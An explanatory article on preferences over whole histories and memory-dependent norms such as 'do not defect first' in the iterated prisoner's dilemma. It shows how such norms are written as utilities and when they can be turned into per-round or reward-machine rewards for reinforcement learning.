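# Preferences over whole histories and norms that depend on memory, such as cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

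## What are a history, a preference over histories and a norm that depends on memory?

A preference over histories ranks whole courses of events, from the first move to the last, whereas simpler models of choice rank single results, such as the money a person gets today. The difference matters for social norms because many of them depend on what happened earlier. Whether someone owes a favour depends on whether she received one, and whether retaliation is fair depends on who started. Game theorists study such cases in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other, which is called defecting. "Do not defect first" is about the simplest rule in this game that depends on past moves.

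### One round and many rounds

In a single round, two players, Anna and Ben, each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Their material payoffs, in points or money, are as follows, with Anna's first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Anna defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Anna wants as many points as she can get from this one round. If Ben cooperates, she gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gets her more either way, so she defects. Ben reasons the same way, and they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like this at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Albert Tucker supplied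 the story about prisoners that gave the game its name.

The numbers in the table measure only material payoffs, which are not necessarily everything a player wants. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains in *Iterated prisoner dilemmas* that discussions of the repeated game constantly confuse the two. If the numbers measured everything Anna wants, she ought to defect in every round regardless of what she believes about Ben, and repetition would raise no puzzle.

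Now suppose Anna and Ben play ten rounds, remember every move, and both know that the tenth round is the last. In round ten, their choices can't affect any later round, so two players who maximise their own points both defect. In round nine they both foresee this, so cooperating can't improve what happens in round ten, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so each player ends with 10 points instead of the 30 they would have earned by cooperating throughout. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. It requires each player to be sure that the other maximises points, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on.

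The other common version has no fixed end, and the game continues after each round with probability *p*. With *p* = 0.9 the players expect ten rounds in all, as before, but they never reach a round that they know to be the last, so they cannot start the backward argument. If both players knew of an upper limit on the number of rounds, however large, the argument would apply again. Mathematically, *p* can also represent a discount on later payoffs.

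It is less clear which version suits real people, and Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein disagree about it in their textbook chapter, *Repeated Games* (1994). Rubinstein holds that laboratory subjects told to play twenty rounds mostly ignore the end until it is close, so the endless game models their reasoning better. Osborne replies that the endless game is compatible with so many outcomes that its fit with the data is uninteresting.

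### Histories and strategies

A history is the sequence of both players' moves up to some point in the game or to its end. If C means cooperate, D means defect and Anna's move is written first, then (C,C), (C,D) is the two-round history in which Anna cooperates twice while Ben cooperates and then defects. The history before the first move is empty. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a ten-round game has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, complete histories.

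A strategy is a plan that gives a move for every history after which the player has to act. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, stress that this includes histories the player will never reach if she follows the plan. Even if Anna intends never to defect, her strategy must include what she would do after having defected, because Ben, in choosing his own move, has to consider what she would do in situations that her plan avoids. The number of strategies grows quickly with the number of rounds. A two-round game has five histories after which Anna must move, so she has 2⁵ = 32 strategies. With three rounds she has 2²¹, more than two million.

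Two of these strategies come up everywhere. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A grim-trigger player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. Suppose that Ben, over five rounds, defects once, in round two, and otherwise cooperates no matter what. A tit-for-tat Anna defects in round three and returns to cooperation in round four, and each ends with 14 points. A grim-trigger Anna defects from round three to the end, which gives her 18 points and Ben 8. (She profits here only because this Ben never hits back.)

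Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second against a field of more than sixty. In a later tournament with much the same set-up, it came fourteenth out of fifty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the prisoner's dilemma stresses how much any strategy's success depends on the strategies it plays against.

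The two strategies also differ in the memory they need. To play tit-for-tat, Anna must remember one move. To play grim trigger, she must know whether anyone has ever defected. This depends on the entire past, but it is a single yes-or-no fact that she can carry from round to round. So a rule can refer to a whole history and still need very little memory.

### Preferences and expected utility

Preferring one history to another means ranking it higher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains a person's choices. On a rival view, common in economics, a preference is only a disposition to choose. The difference matters more than usual here, because the rival view implies that two players who make the same moves in every situation have the same preferences. We can sensibly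 ask whether Anna cooperates out of calculation or because she minds being the one who starts a fight only if preferences are judgements.

Players rarely know which history their strategy will lead to, so they also need preferences over lotteries, meaning assignments of probabilities to histories. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944 when numbers can represent such preferences. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate their four axioms for histories:

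- Completeness: given any two lotteries, Anna prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third lottery.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

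Anna's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if someone could give each history a number, its utility, such that she always ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the sum of each history's utility times its probability. The numbers are unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. The theorem doesn't require outcomes to be brief, and *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states it for trajectories, another word for histories. Anyone whose preferences over histories can't be represented this way must therefore violate at least one of the axioms.

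Suppose Anna cares only about her total points over ten rounds, and thinks that Ben plays tit-for-tat with probability *q* and otherwise always defects. If she plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, she gets 32 points against a tit-for-tat Ben and 9 against a defecting one. If she always defects, she gets 14 or 10. The first plan has the higher expected utility when 9 + 23*q* exceeds 10 + 4*q*, which requires *q* to be above 1/19, or only about 5 per cent.

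The probabilities in this example are Anna's degrees of belief, because a player usually has only beliefs about what an opponent she has never met will do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had objective chances in mind, but the formalism allows either reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains.

The most doubtful axiom is completeness, which requires Anna to rank every pair of histories. Nobody has a considered view on every pair among a million histories, and many philosophers deny that rationality demands one. The usual weaker requirement is that the gaps in her ranking can be filled without breaking the other axioms. That seems enough for norms, because a person who holds that one should not defect first has a definite opinion about certain comparisons and may have none about the rest.

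### Rounds, states and whole histories

A player's preferences can be about single rounds, the state of the world at one moment, or the whole history. Suppose Anna and Ben play two rounds. In one history, Anna defects while Ben cooperates, and then Ben defects while Anna cooperates, written (D,C), (C,D). In the other, the same rounds occur in the opposite order, (C,D), (D,C). Both histories end with a score of 5 to 5, so they are equally good to Anna if she adds up the values of single rounds or looks only at the final score. But Anna defects first in one history and Ben does in the other, and if she cares about that, only a preference over whole histories can express it. If she would rather not defect first, discounting later payoffs makes things worse, because it favours the history in which she does so and gets her 5 points earlier.

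The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, gives an example from outside game theory. Someone wants to write a book that will find a reader in each of the thousand years to come, without a single year's gap. No snapshot of the world, in any year, shows whether she has succeeded. The records of earlier readers may have vanished, or someone may have forged them. Her goal concerns the whole course of events, and Ngo thinks the same of much ordinary morality, in particular of people who care about duties and virtues. (He later added a note that he no longer trusted the two formal definitions of coherence in his post, though he stood by its broad thrust. The book example does not depend on them.)

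How much a preference over histories differs from one over states depends on what records exist and whether anyone can rely on them. A complete enough snapshot might contain the past. Ngo considers a version of this objection: if the laws of physics are reversible, the present state of the universe fixes every earlier one. He sets it aside because his claim concerns the large-scale features of the world that people can inspect. His answer is convincing for the book, but much less so for a ten-round game on a computer, where the programmer can make the state include what Anna cares about by adding a line to the scoreboard showing who defected first.

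In the general definition of a game that Osborne and Rubinstein use, players have preferences only over complete histories. Judging a history round by round requires an extra assumption. For repeated games, *Repeated Games* assumes weak separability: if Anna likes one outcome of a round at least as much as another, then replacing the second with the first in any round of any history, with everything else unchanged, never makes that history worse for her.

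The norm "do not defect first" violates the condition. Suppose Anna wants points but cares more about not defecting first than about the 2 points she would gain by it. She is in the second and last round of a game and expects Ben to cooperate. If both cooperated in round one, she prefers (C,C) to (D,C) now, even though this gives her a total of 6 points rather than 8. If Ben defected on her in round one, she prefers (D,C) to (C,C), which gives her a total of 5 rather than 3. Her ranking of the same two outcomes depends on what happened in round one, so no single ranking of rounds can describe her preferences. Schwarz similarly notes that whether a person prefers water or wine, all else equal, depends on what "all else" is.

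The norm depends on memory because it forbids a move after some histories and allows the same move after others. "Never defect" is stricter but does not depend on memory, since it forbids defection in every round, whatever happened before.

### Strategy, belief and utility

The past can affect how Anna plays without affecting what she values. Most of the confusion about norms in repeated games comes from treating these two effects as the same.

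Anna's strategy may use memory even if her utility is just the sum of her points. If she is selfish, she may still play tit-for-tat because she expects Ben to answer each of her moves in kind. She uses his last move to choose her own, but she cares only about her total points, not about who defected first. *Repeated Games* calls such strategies "social norms", which players follow because they care about future payoffs. That is a reasonable use of the phrase, but it describes how people act without specifying what they want.

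A player can also use memory as evidence about its opponent. A program by Jiawei Li won one of the tournaments held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book. It played tit-for-tat for six rounds, used the replies to guess which strategy it faced, and then played the best response to that strategy. If it had been truthfully told its opponent's strategy at the start, it would have had no use for the history of those six rounds.

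Alternatively, the utility itself may depend on the past. If Anna dislikes having defected first, she ranks histories partly by who defected first, and she can do so with hardly any memory. She needs no memory to always cooperate, and only one round's worth to play tit-for-tat. A longer memory would help her score more points, since she is free to defect after Ben's first defection, but forgetting does not change what she cares about. Ngo gives an example, which he credits to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, in which a person wants to play a great song in its entirety and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest. Likewise, if Anna defected first and has forgotten it, the history is still worse by her own standard.

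In the early rounds of a long game, these players can behave identically. They behave differently in the final round if Anna and Ben both know it is final and have cooperated in every round before it. The selfish Anna then defects, however good her memory and whatever she believes about Ben, while the Anna who minds being the first to defect gives up the extra points by cooperating. Some norms therefore require only a clever strategy or a well-informed belief, while others require a utility that depends on the past. The question is which norms belong to the second group, how many points a player gives up by holding them, and what records she must keep and be able to trust.

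## How is a norm such as "do not defect first" written as a utility over histories?

Suppose Anna likes points but minds being the first to defect. To turn this into a utility, we have to say how many points the norm is worth to her. The simplest way is to add up her material payoffs over the whole history and subtract a fixed amount for every time she breaks the norm:

*U*(*h*) = (total of Anna's material payoffs in *h*) − λ × *V*(*h*)

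Here *h* is a complete history, *V*(*h*) is the number of violations Anna commits in it, and λ is the norm penalty. Since λ is an amount of points, λ = 4 means that Anna would give up as many as 4 points to avoid one violation. At λ = 0 she is selfish. (How large λ must be before she and Ben cooperate depends partly on what they expect of each other.)

The content of the norm lies entirely in *V*, and rules that sound almost alike in English can give quite different counts.

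### Counting violations

Write *a*ₜ for Anna's move in round *t* and *b*ₜ for Ben's. Here are three ways to count.

- Count (a), defecting first: Anna commits a violation if *a*ₜ = D and both players cooperated in every round before *t*. She can do this only once in a game, because her own defection ends the clean history.
- Count (b), defecting on a cooperator: Anna commits a violation in every round where *a*ₜ = D and *b*ₜ₋₁ = C.
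- Count (c), departing from tit-for-tat: Anna commits a violation in every round where *a*ₜ differs from *b*ₜ₋₁. Cooperating after Ben has defected counts as much as defecting after he has cooperated.

Ben has no previous move in round one, so counts (b) and (c) need a convention for that round. If we treat him as having cooperated before the game began, Anna's defecting in round one is a violation on all three counts.

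The counts come apart in this six-round history:

| Round | Anna, Ben | Anna's points | Count (a) | Count (b) | Count (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | C, C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | C, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | C, C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | D, C | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | C, C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 17 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Utility with λ = 4 | | | 17 | 13 | 9 |

Ben defects in round three. Anna cooperates in round four, then defects in round five, after Ben has gone back to cooperating. By count (a) she has no violations, since Ben defected before she did. By count (b) she has one, because she retaliated a round too late. By count (c) she has two, one for failing to retaliate in round four and one for defecting in round five. If she had defected in round four and cooperated in round five, with Ben's moves unchanged, she would have had the same 17 points and no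 violations on any count.

### The same formula in economics

Economists use much the same formula to explain why people in experiments share money with strangers. López-Pérez (2008), in *Aversion to norm-breaking*, defines a norm as a rule that permits one or more moves in every situation where a player has to move. A player who holds the norm has a utility equal to her material payoff *x* if she has always complied. Otherwise her utility is *x* − γ*r*, where γ measures how strongly she holds the norm and *r* is the number of players who complied. The term γ*r* is subtracted only once, however often she deviates.

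He uses a fairness norm that directs players towards the outcome that best combines a large total payoff with a small gap between the best-off and worst-off players. Once a player knows that someone has deviated, the norm allows that player any move. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation throughout gives the largest total and no gap, so the norm amounts to "do not defect first", and the penalty almost matches count (a).

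López-Pérez's formula differs from count (a) when both players defect first at the same moment. Take a one-round game in which Anna expects Ben to defect, and let γ and λ both be 4. Under count (a), she gets 1 − 4 = −3 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so she cooperates and lets him exploit her. Under López-Pérez's formula, *r* is 0 when both deviate, so she incurs no penalty, gets 1 by defecting, and defects. López-Pérez interprets the penalty as shame, which he thinks depends on how a person's conduct compares with other people's. Someone who thinks that expecting the other player to defect is no excuse for defecting will prefer count (a).

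A flat penalty is also the same for small and large violations. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, let the penalty grow with the deviation. Their example is the dictator game, in which one player alone divides a pie, here of size 2. If the norm is to keep half, a player who keeps *x* has utility *x* − φ*g*(|*x* − 1|), where φ is her sensitivity to the norm and *g* rises more and more steeply. If *g* squares the deviation, a player with φ = 1 keeps 1.5. With a flat penalty she would keep either exactly half or everything, but real offers, as López-Pérez concedes, are scattered between nothing and half.

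Anna either cooperates or defects, but the harm from a defection can vary. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri proposed a penalty equal to a sensitivity *k* times the largest loss that a violation causes to any player who follows the norm (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020, *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*). A cooperator loses 3 points when the other player defects, so *k* = 4/3 gives a penalty of 4. Bicchieri adds that people want to conform only if they believe that enough others will conform and that enough others think they should, but a list of moves does not record those beliefs.

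All of these formulas let the modeller choose whichever norm fits the data. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2021), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, accept this criticism and try to derive the norm from the payoffs. They measure a player's dissatisfaction with an outcome by adding up how much more she would have received in each outcome that gives her more. They sum this over the players and rescale the total to a number η between −1 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. Utility is then *u* + φη, where *u* is the player's own payoff. In a single round of our game, total dissatisfaction is 4 if both cooperate, 9 if one defects and 12 if both do, so η is 1, −0.25 and −1 respectively.

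This is an elegant way to limit the modeller's freedom, but it yields a different norm from "do not defect first". A player who cared only about η would cooperate even with someone she expected to defect. Because η depends only on final payoffs, it is the same for two histories that both end 5 to 5, regardless of who defected first. The order of events matters only through a separate norm of punishment. *On Injunctive Norms* (Juan-Bartroli, 2025) instead derives judgements of appropriateness from universalisation, which means asking what would happen if everyone acted alike.

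Experimenters can at least measure the weight on the norm, φ, separately from the game they want to explain. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018), in *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*, give people a choice between two actions and tell them that "the rule is" to take the one that costs them money. They use the amount a person gives up to obey as a measure of φ.

### Permission to retaliate and the duty to retaliate

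"Do not defect first" is a prohibition, so once Ben has defected, Anna may retaliate but does not have to. Count (b) is also a prohibition, but it applies more often. Tit-for-tat permits exactly one move after every history, so Anna must retaliate when Ben has defected.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this duty matters when Anna wants to make peace, even though defecting always gets her more points in the round itself. Suppose both play tit-for-tat and Ben defects once. Anna defects in the next round while he cooperates, then he defects while she cooperates, and so on, so each alternates between 5 points and 0. Anna could end this by cooperating once when it is her turn to defect. Under counts (a) and (b) she loses nothing for doing so. Under count (c) she loses 4 points, while peace gains her only one point every two rounds. With eight rounds left, she gets 8 × 3 − 4 = 20 by ending the feud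 and 4 × 5 = 20 by continuing it.

In other games retaliation costs money, and a duty to retaliate can explain why people do it anyway. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov define a norm as a full strategy for each player, with one right choice in every situation. By this definition "do not defect first" isn't yet a norm, since it doesn't say what to do after a defection. They apply the definition to the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the norm is to reject anything below half, a responder who accepts 0.5 out of 2 breaks it and has utility 0.5 − φ. She gets 0 by rejecting, so she rejects if φ is above 0.5.

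López-Pérez gets the same rejection without a duty to reject. His norm lets the responder accept or reject an unfair offer, but he gives her a second emotion, anger, which subtracts α times the offender's payoff from her utility. Accepting 0.5 then gives her 0.5 − 1.5α, so she rejects if α is above 1/3. We therefore can't tell from a single rejection whether she thought she had to retaliate or merely wanted to. He suggests checking whether people still punish when few others do. In his model, shame is weaker when fewer people comply, so someone who punishes to avoid shame should stop, whereas someone who punishes out of anger should carry on.

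### Forgiveness

A permission to retaliate needs a time limit. If Ben defects in round three of a hundred-round game, count (a) leaves Anna free to defect in the remaining ninety-seven. López-Pérez himself calls a norm that allows anything after one transgression "rather eccentric", and notes that many people want punishment to be proportionate to the offence.

Count (b) limits Anna to one round of retaliation, and we can extend the limit to any number of rounds *k*. Anna commits a violation if she defects after Ben has cooperated in each of the previous *k* rounds, counting rounds before the first as cooperation. With *k* = 1, this is count (b). With *k* = 2, the delayed revenge in the six-round history is permissible, and her utility is 17 rather than 13. The rule has to refer to Ben's defections alone, because if it also counted Anna's, her own retaliation would keep renewing her permission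 to defect.

The limit still allows feuds. When the players take turns retaliating, each is always answering a recent defection, so only the first defection breaks the norm. One remedy is to let only violations justify retaliation, so that Anna may defect if Ben has *broken the norm* in the last *k* rounds. The definition isn't circular, because whether a defection breaks the norm depends only on earlier rounds. After Ben's first defection, Anna may defect for *k* rounds, but her retaliation doesn't entitle Ben to defect in return.

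In their 2021 theory, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov adjust the severity of punishment instead of its duration. A violator should end up with a payoff between what she would have got by complying and the lowest payoff in the game. The worse her violation, the closer her payoff should be to the lowest. If those two payoffs are 3 and 0, a violation half as bad as the worst possible should leave her with 1.5. They treat every payoff below that target as equally appropriate, so their theory sets a minimum punishment but no maximum.

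### Finite penalties and absolute bans

If the penalty for breaking the norm is finite, a player will break it when the stakes are high enough. If all the payoffs were tripled, defecting on a cooperator would gain Anna 6 points instead of 2, and a penalty of 4 would no longer stop her. López-Pérez derives the same effect in the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass, and the pot grows with each pass. In the four-move version, a player who holds López-Pérez's fairness norm passes at the last move only if γ is above 1.6. If the experimenter quadruples every payment, γ must be above 6.4.

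Some people will feel that a norm is too weak if enough points can make up for breaking it. We can instead write it as an absolute ban, using a lexical ranking, which orders histories the way a dictionary orders words. Anna compares histories first by the number of violations and uses points only to break ties. When she is unsure which history will result, she compares the expected number of violations first and then expected points.

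A ranking of this kind breaks the continuity axiom, because sometimes no gamble between a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as the one in between. In a single round, Anna gets 3 points if both players cooperate, 0 if she cooperates and Ben defects, and 1 if both defect, in which case she has broken the norm. If breaking the norm instead subtracts a penalty of λ = 4, the utilities are 3, 0 and −3, so a fair coin toss between mutual cooperation and mutual defection is exactly as good to her as being exploited.

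Under the ban, Anna ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but no gamble between mutual cooperation and mutual defection is exactly as good to her as certain exploitation. If the gamble carries even a one-in-a-billion chance of mutual defection, she prefers certain exploitation, because the gamble might involve a violation. If the chance is zero, the gamble is simply mutual cooperation, which she prefers to exploitation. Her preferences satisfy the other three axioms, but no assignment of one number to each history can represent them by expected utility.

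Raising λ brings Anna closer to the ban without reaching it. In the example, she is indifferent when the chance of mutual cooperation is (λ − 1)/(λ + 2), which is about 97 per cent at λ = 100 and stays below 100 per cent however large λ gets. In the limit that Kimbrough and Vostroknutov describe, where φ goes to infinity, the player stops caring about payoffs altogether, while a player under a ban still prefers more points among equally clean histories.

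In a game with a fixed end, a large enough penalty λ leads to the same choices as the ban if Anna knows which history will follow from each choice. Ten rounds give her between 0 and 50 points, so any λ above 50 ranks all the histories just as the ban does. The penalty and the ban can lead to different choices only under risk. At λ = 51 she would accept a 1 per cent chance of breaking the norm in return for one extra point, since the risk lowers her expected utility by only 0.51. Under the ban she would refuse that risk for any number of points. That seems too strict for a norm about ordinary cooperation, because nearly every choice carries some small risk of a violation, and points would then matter only where the risks were exactly equal.

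## When can such a utility be paid out as a reward for each round?

The utility *U* gives one number to a whole history, but a program learning to play the game usually gets feedback in smaller pieces. In reinforcement learning, the program takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect a larger total. Standard methods assume a Markov reward, which the designer can compute from the latest step alone. The program can then estimate how good an action is in a given situation without considering how that situation arose. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis conjectures that maximising the expected sum of such rewards captures everything we mean by goals and purposes.

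Suppose a designer wants to train a program to play Anna's part, with a penalty of λ = 4 for being the first to defect. The reward for a round in which Anna defects and Ben cooperates must then depend on the history. It should be 1 if nobody has defected before and 5, her points for the round, if someone has. If it is always 5, the reward leaves out the norm entirely. If it is always 1, Anna is also penalized for retaliating, and she learns something closer to "never defect".

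### Paying out the change in utility

A simple trick turns any utility over histories into rewards. After each round, as Bowling and colleagues point out, the designer can pay the utility of the history so far minus its utility one round earlier:

*r*(*t*; *h*) = *U*(*h*·*t*) − *U*(*h*)

Here *h* is the history before the round, *t* is the pair of moves in that round, and *h*·*t* is *h* with *t* added at the end. The rewards over a game sum to the utility of the complete history, because every intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once.

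In the history (C,C), (C,D), (D,C), with Anna's move first as before, the utility is 3 after one round, 3 after two and 8 after three, so the rewards are 3, 0 and 5. In the history (C,C), (D,C), the utility is 3 and then 4, so the rewards are 3 and 1. The round (D,C) correctly earns Anna 5 when she is retaliating and 1 when she defects first.

The trick always works, but only because the reward may depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. Learning from it is also hard, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. In a ten-round game, Anna can face 349,525 different histories when she has to move, and a program that treated each as a separate situation would meet most of them rarely or never. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give this growth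 as one reason to concentrate on Markov rewards.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction to split a reward for a whole trajectory into step rewards, which requires assuming that different beginnings never share a representation. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assigns a value to the whole trajectory without assuming that it is a sum of rewards. That is enough for comparing policies, but a program that learns step by step would get no feedback until the end of the game.

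### The condition for a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, to the four of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Write *t*·*A* for the lottery in which round *t* happens first and lottery *A* decides the rest. The axiom requires that each possible round *t* has a number γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries *A* and *B*,

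1/(1+γ(*t*)) (*t*·*A*) + γ(*t*)/(1+γ(*t*)) *B* ∼ 1/(1+γ(*t*)) (*t*·*B*) + γ(*t*)/(1+γ(*t*)) *A*

where ∼ means that Anna is indifferent. (This γ has nothing to do with the γ in López-Pérez's formula.)

In the simplest case, where γ(*t*) = 1, the axiom requires Anna to be indifferent between two coin tosses. The first gives her round *t* followed by *A* if the coin lands heads, and *B* alone if it lands tails. The second gives her round *t* followed by *B* on heads, and *A* alone on tails. Both give her an even chance of going through *t* and an even chance of each continuation. They differ only in which continuation comes after *t*.

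For other values of γ(*t*), it helps to rewrite the axiom in terms of utilities:

*U*(*t*·*A*) − *U*(*t*·*B*) = γ(*t*) × [*U*(*A*) − *U*(*B*)]

Putting the same round in front of two continuations multiplies the difference in their utility by γ(*t*). The difference can stay the same or shrink, even to zero, but it cannot grow or change sign.

According to their Markov Reward Theorem, Anna's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward *r*(*t*) for each kind of round such that

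*U*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*U*(*h*)

with the empty history worth 0. In words, a history is worth the reward for its first round plus the rest of the history, discounted by γ(*t*). If we apply the formula again to the rest, and so on to the end, we get a discounted sum of rewards. The main step of the proof is short. Let *A* be the history *h* and let *B* be the empty history. The equation for the gap becomes *U*(*t*·*h*) − *U*(*t*) = γ(*t*)*U*(*h*), and we only have to give *U*(*t*) the name *r*(*t*).

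The discount can differ from one kind of round to another. If γ(*t*) = 1 for every *t*, the utility is a plain sum, and if γ is a constant below 1, it is the usual discounted sum. If γ(*t*) = 0 for a round, nothing after that round matters to Anna.

Bowling and colleagues also show that if γ(*t*) may be any positive number, then, given the other four axioms, the axiom is equivalent to memorylessness, the condition that Anna prefers *A* to *B* exactly when she prefers *t* followed by *A* to *t* followed by *B*. The past may then change how strongly she prefers one continuation to another, but not which one she prefers.

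### Why "do not defect first" fails the condition

Among histories of one round, (C,C) is worth 3 to Anna and (D,C) is worth 5 − 4 = 1, where the 4 is subtracted because she defected first. She therefore prefers (C,C) by 2.

Adding the round (C,D), in which Ben defects on her, to the start of both histories makes them worth 3 and 5. She now prefers the one in which she defects, again by 2. This is the same reversal that violated weak separability earlier.

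The gap has gone from 2 to −2, so γ(C,D) would have to be −1. The axiom doesn't allow that, so no reward that depends only on the moves of the current round can represent her preferences. Rescaling her utility would not help, because both gaps would change by the same factor.

Making the penalty smaller doesn't solve the problem, because any penalty λ > 0 breaks the axiom, even one too small to change anything Anna does. The gap between (C,C) and (C,D) is 3, and it is still 3 when (C,D) comes first, so γ(C,D) must be exactly 1. The gap between (C,C) and (D,C) must then also stay the same when (C,D) comes first. But it changes from λ − 2 to −2, so the axiom holds only if λ = 0.

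Turning the norm into an absolute ban does not help either. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop the continuity axiom and show that the reward for each step then becomes a list of numbers. Here the list would be minus the number of Anna's violations, then her points, and totals would be compared on points only when violations are equal. But the theorem still assumes memorylessness, which the ban violates because a defection by Ben reverses Anna's preference between (C,C) and (D,C), as it does with a penalty.

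### One extra bit

The designer can solve it by adding one bit to the record of each round, which answers the question "has anyone defected before this round?" The reward then depends on the latest record alone:

| Anna, Ben | Reward if nobody has defected before | Reward if someone has |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3 | 3 |
| C, D | 0 | 0 |
| D, C | 1 | 5 |
| D, D | −3 | 1 |

In the six-round history used earlier to compare the three ways of counting violations, Ben defects in round three and Anna in round five. The rewards for the six rounds are now 3, 3, 0, 3, 5 and 3. They add up to 17, the same as the history's utility under count (a), the count for defecting first.

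The bit records the same yes-or-no fact that a grim-trigger player has to remember. A program that sees the round number and the bit has at most 19 situations to learn about in a ten-round game, instead of 349,525.

This is consistent with the theorem because defecting in a clean history and defecting after a defection are now different steps, each with its own reward. The comparison that violated the axiom no longer arises, because a round marked "nobody has defected" cannot follow a round in which Ben defected. Bowling and colleagues suggest a version of their axiom for such cases that would need to hold only for sequences the bookkeeping could produce.

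Anna also has to see the bit. If only the designer sees it, defecting on a cooperator will sometimes give her a reward of 1 and sometimes 5 in situations that look the same to her.

### Reward machines

The bit is a small example of a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states that updates its state after each round. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) build rewards out of such devices in *Reward Machines*. A reward machine has a starting state, a rule for changing state when certain events happen, and a rule for what reward to give in each state. In their running example, a program moves around an office and has to fetch and deliver coffee without stepping on any decorations. The reward for reaching the office is 1 if the program has the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, so the machine needs one state for "no coffee yet" and another for "has coffee".

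The machine for "do not defect first" also has two states. Draw two circles and label them "clean" and "defected". The game starts in "clean". One arrow loops from "clean" back to itself, for the round (C,C), and pays 3. Three arrows lead from "clean" to "defected": (C,D) pays 0, (D,C) pays 1 and (D,D) pays −3. Four more arrows loop from "defected" back to itself and pay the ordinary points, 3, 0, 5 and 1. No arrow leads back to "clean", because nobody can undo a first defection. (Other norms need more states, sometimes very many.)

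Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a reward that isn't Markov in the environment's situations becomes Markov when each situation is paired with a machine state. Every policy has the same expected return under either description, so ordinary learning algorithms work without modification. Q-learning, one of the simplest, keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. With a reward machine, the table has a separate entry for each machine state. If Anna defects while Ben cooperates and the history is clean, the program moves its estimate for "defect when clean" towards 1 plus the discounted value of the best action in "defected".

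The machine can also speed up learning. After each round, the program can work out what reward the same moves would have earned in every other machine state, and learn from those imagined rounds too. For example, when Anna gets 5 for defecting after Ben has defected, she can also learn that defecting would have earned her 1 in a clean history. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these imagined rounds still finds the best policy in the long run if the program keeps trying every action in every situation.

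Their proof assumes that the environment behaves the same way whatever state the machine is in. That is reasonable for an office, whose corridors do not change when someone picks up a coffee, but Ben may well play differently after a defection. If he does, the situations Anna observes would have to include whatever his behaviour depends on, or she would draw wrong conclusions from the imagined rounds.

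A machine with a single state can output any Markov reward, but no finite machine can count without limit, so none can implement the norm "never defect more often than Ben has" in an endless game. The original machines also output a fixed number for each transition, which does not fit a game whose payoffs vary at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) removes that restriction. Random payoffs are a milder problem than misread moves, which can put the machine in the wrong state.

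### Whether a norm needs memory depends on what the agent observes

Count (b), which penalizes Anna for defecting after Ben cooperated in the previous round, also refers to the past. If the record of a round contains only that round's moves, count (b) fails the axiom with the same numbers. On their own, (C,C) is worth 3 and (D,C) is worth 1, since we treat Ben as having cooperated before the game. After a round of (C,D), they are worth 3 and 5.

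Suppose instead that Anna sees the previous round's moves whenever she chooses. Abel and colleagues define a Markov reward as one that may depend only on the present situation, the action and the next situation. The present situation shows what Ben did last time, and the next one will show what he does now. So the designer can give Anna her points for the round, minus 4 if she defects when Ben cooperated in the previous round, and count (b) needs no extra bit.

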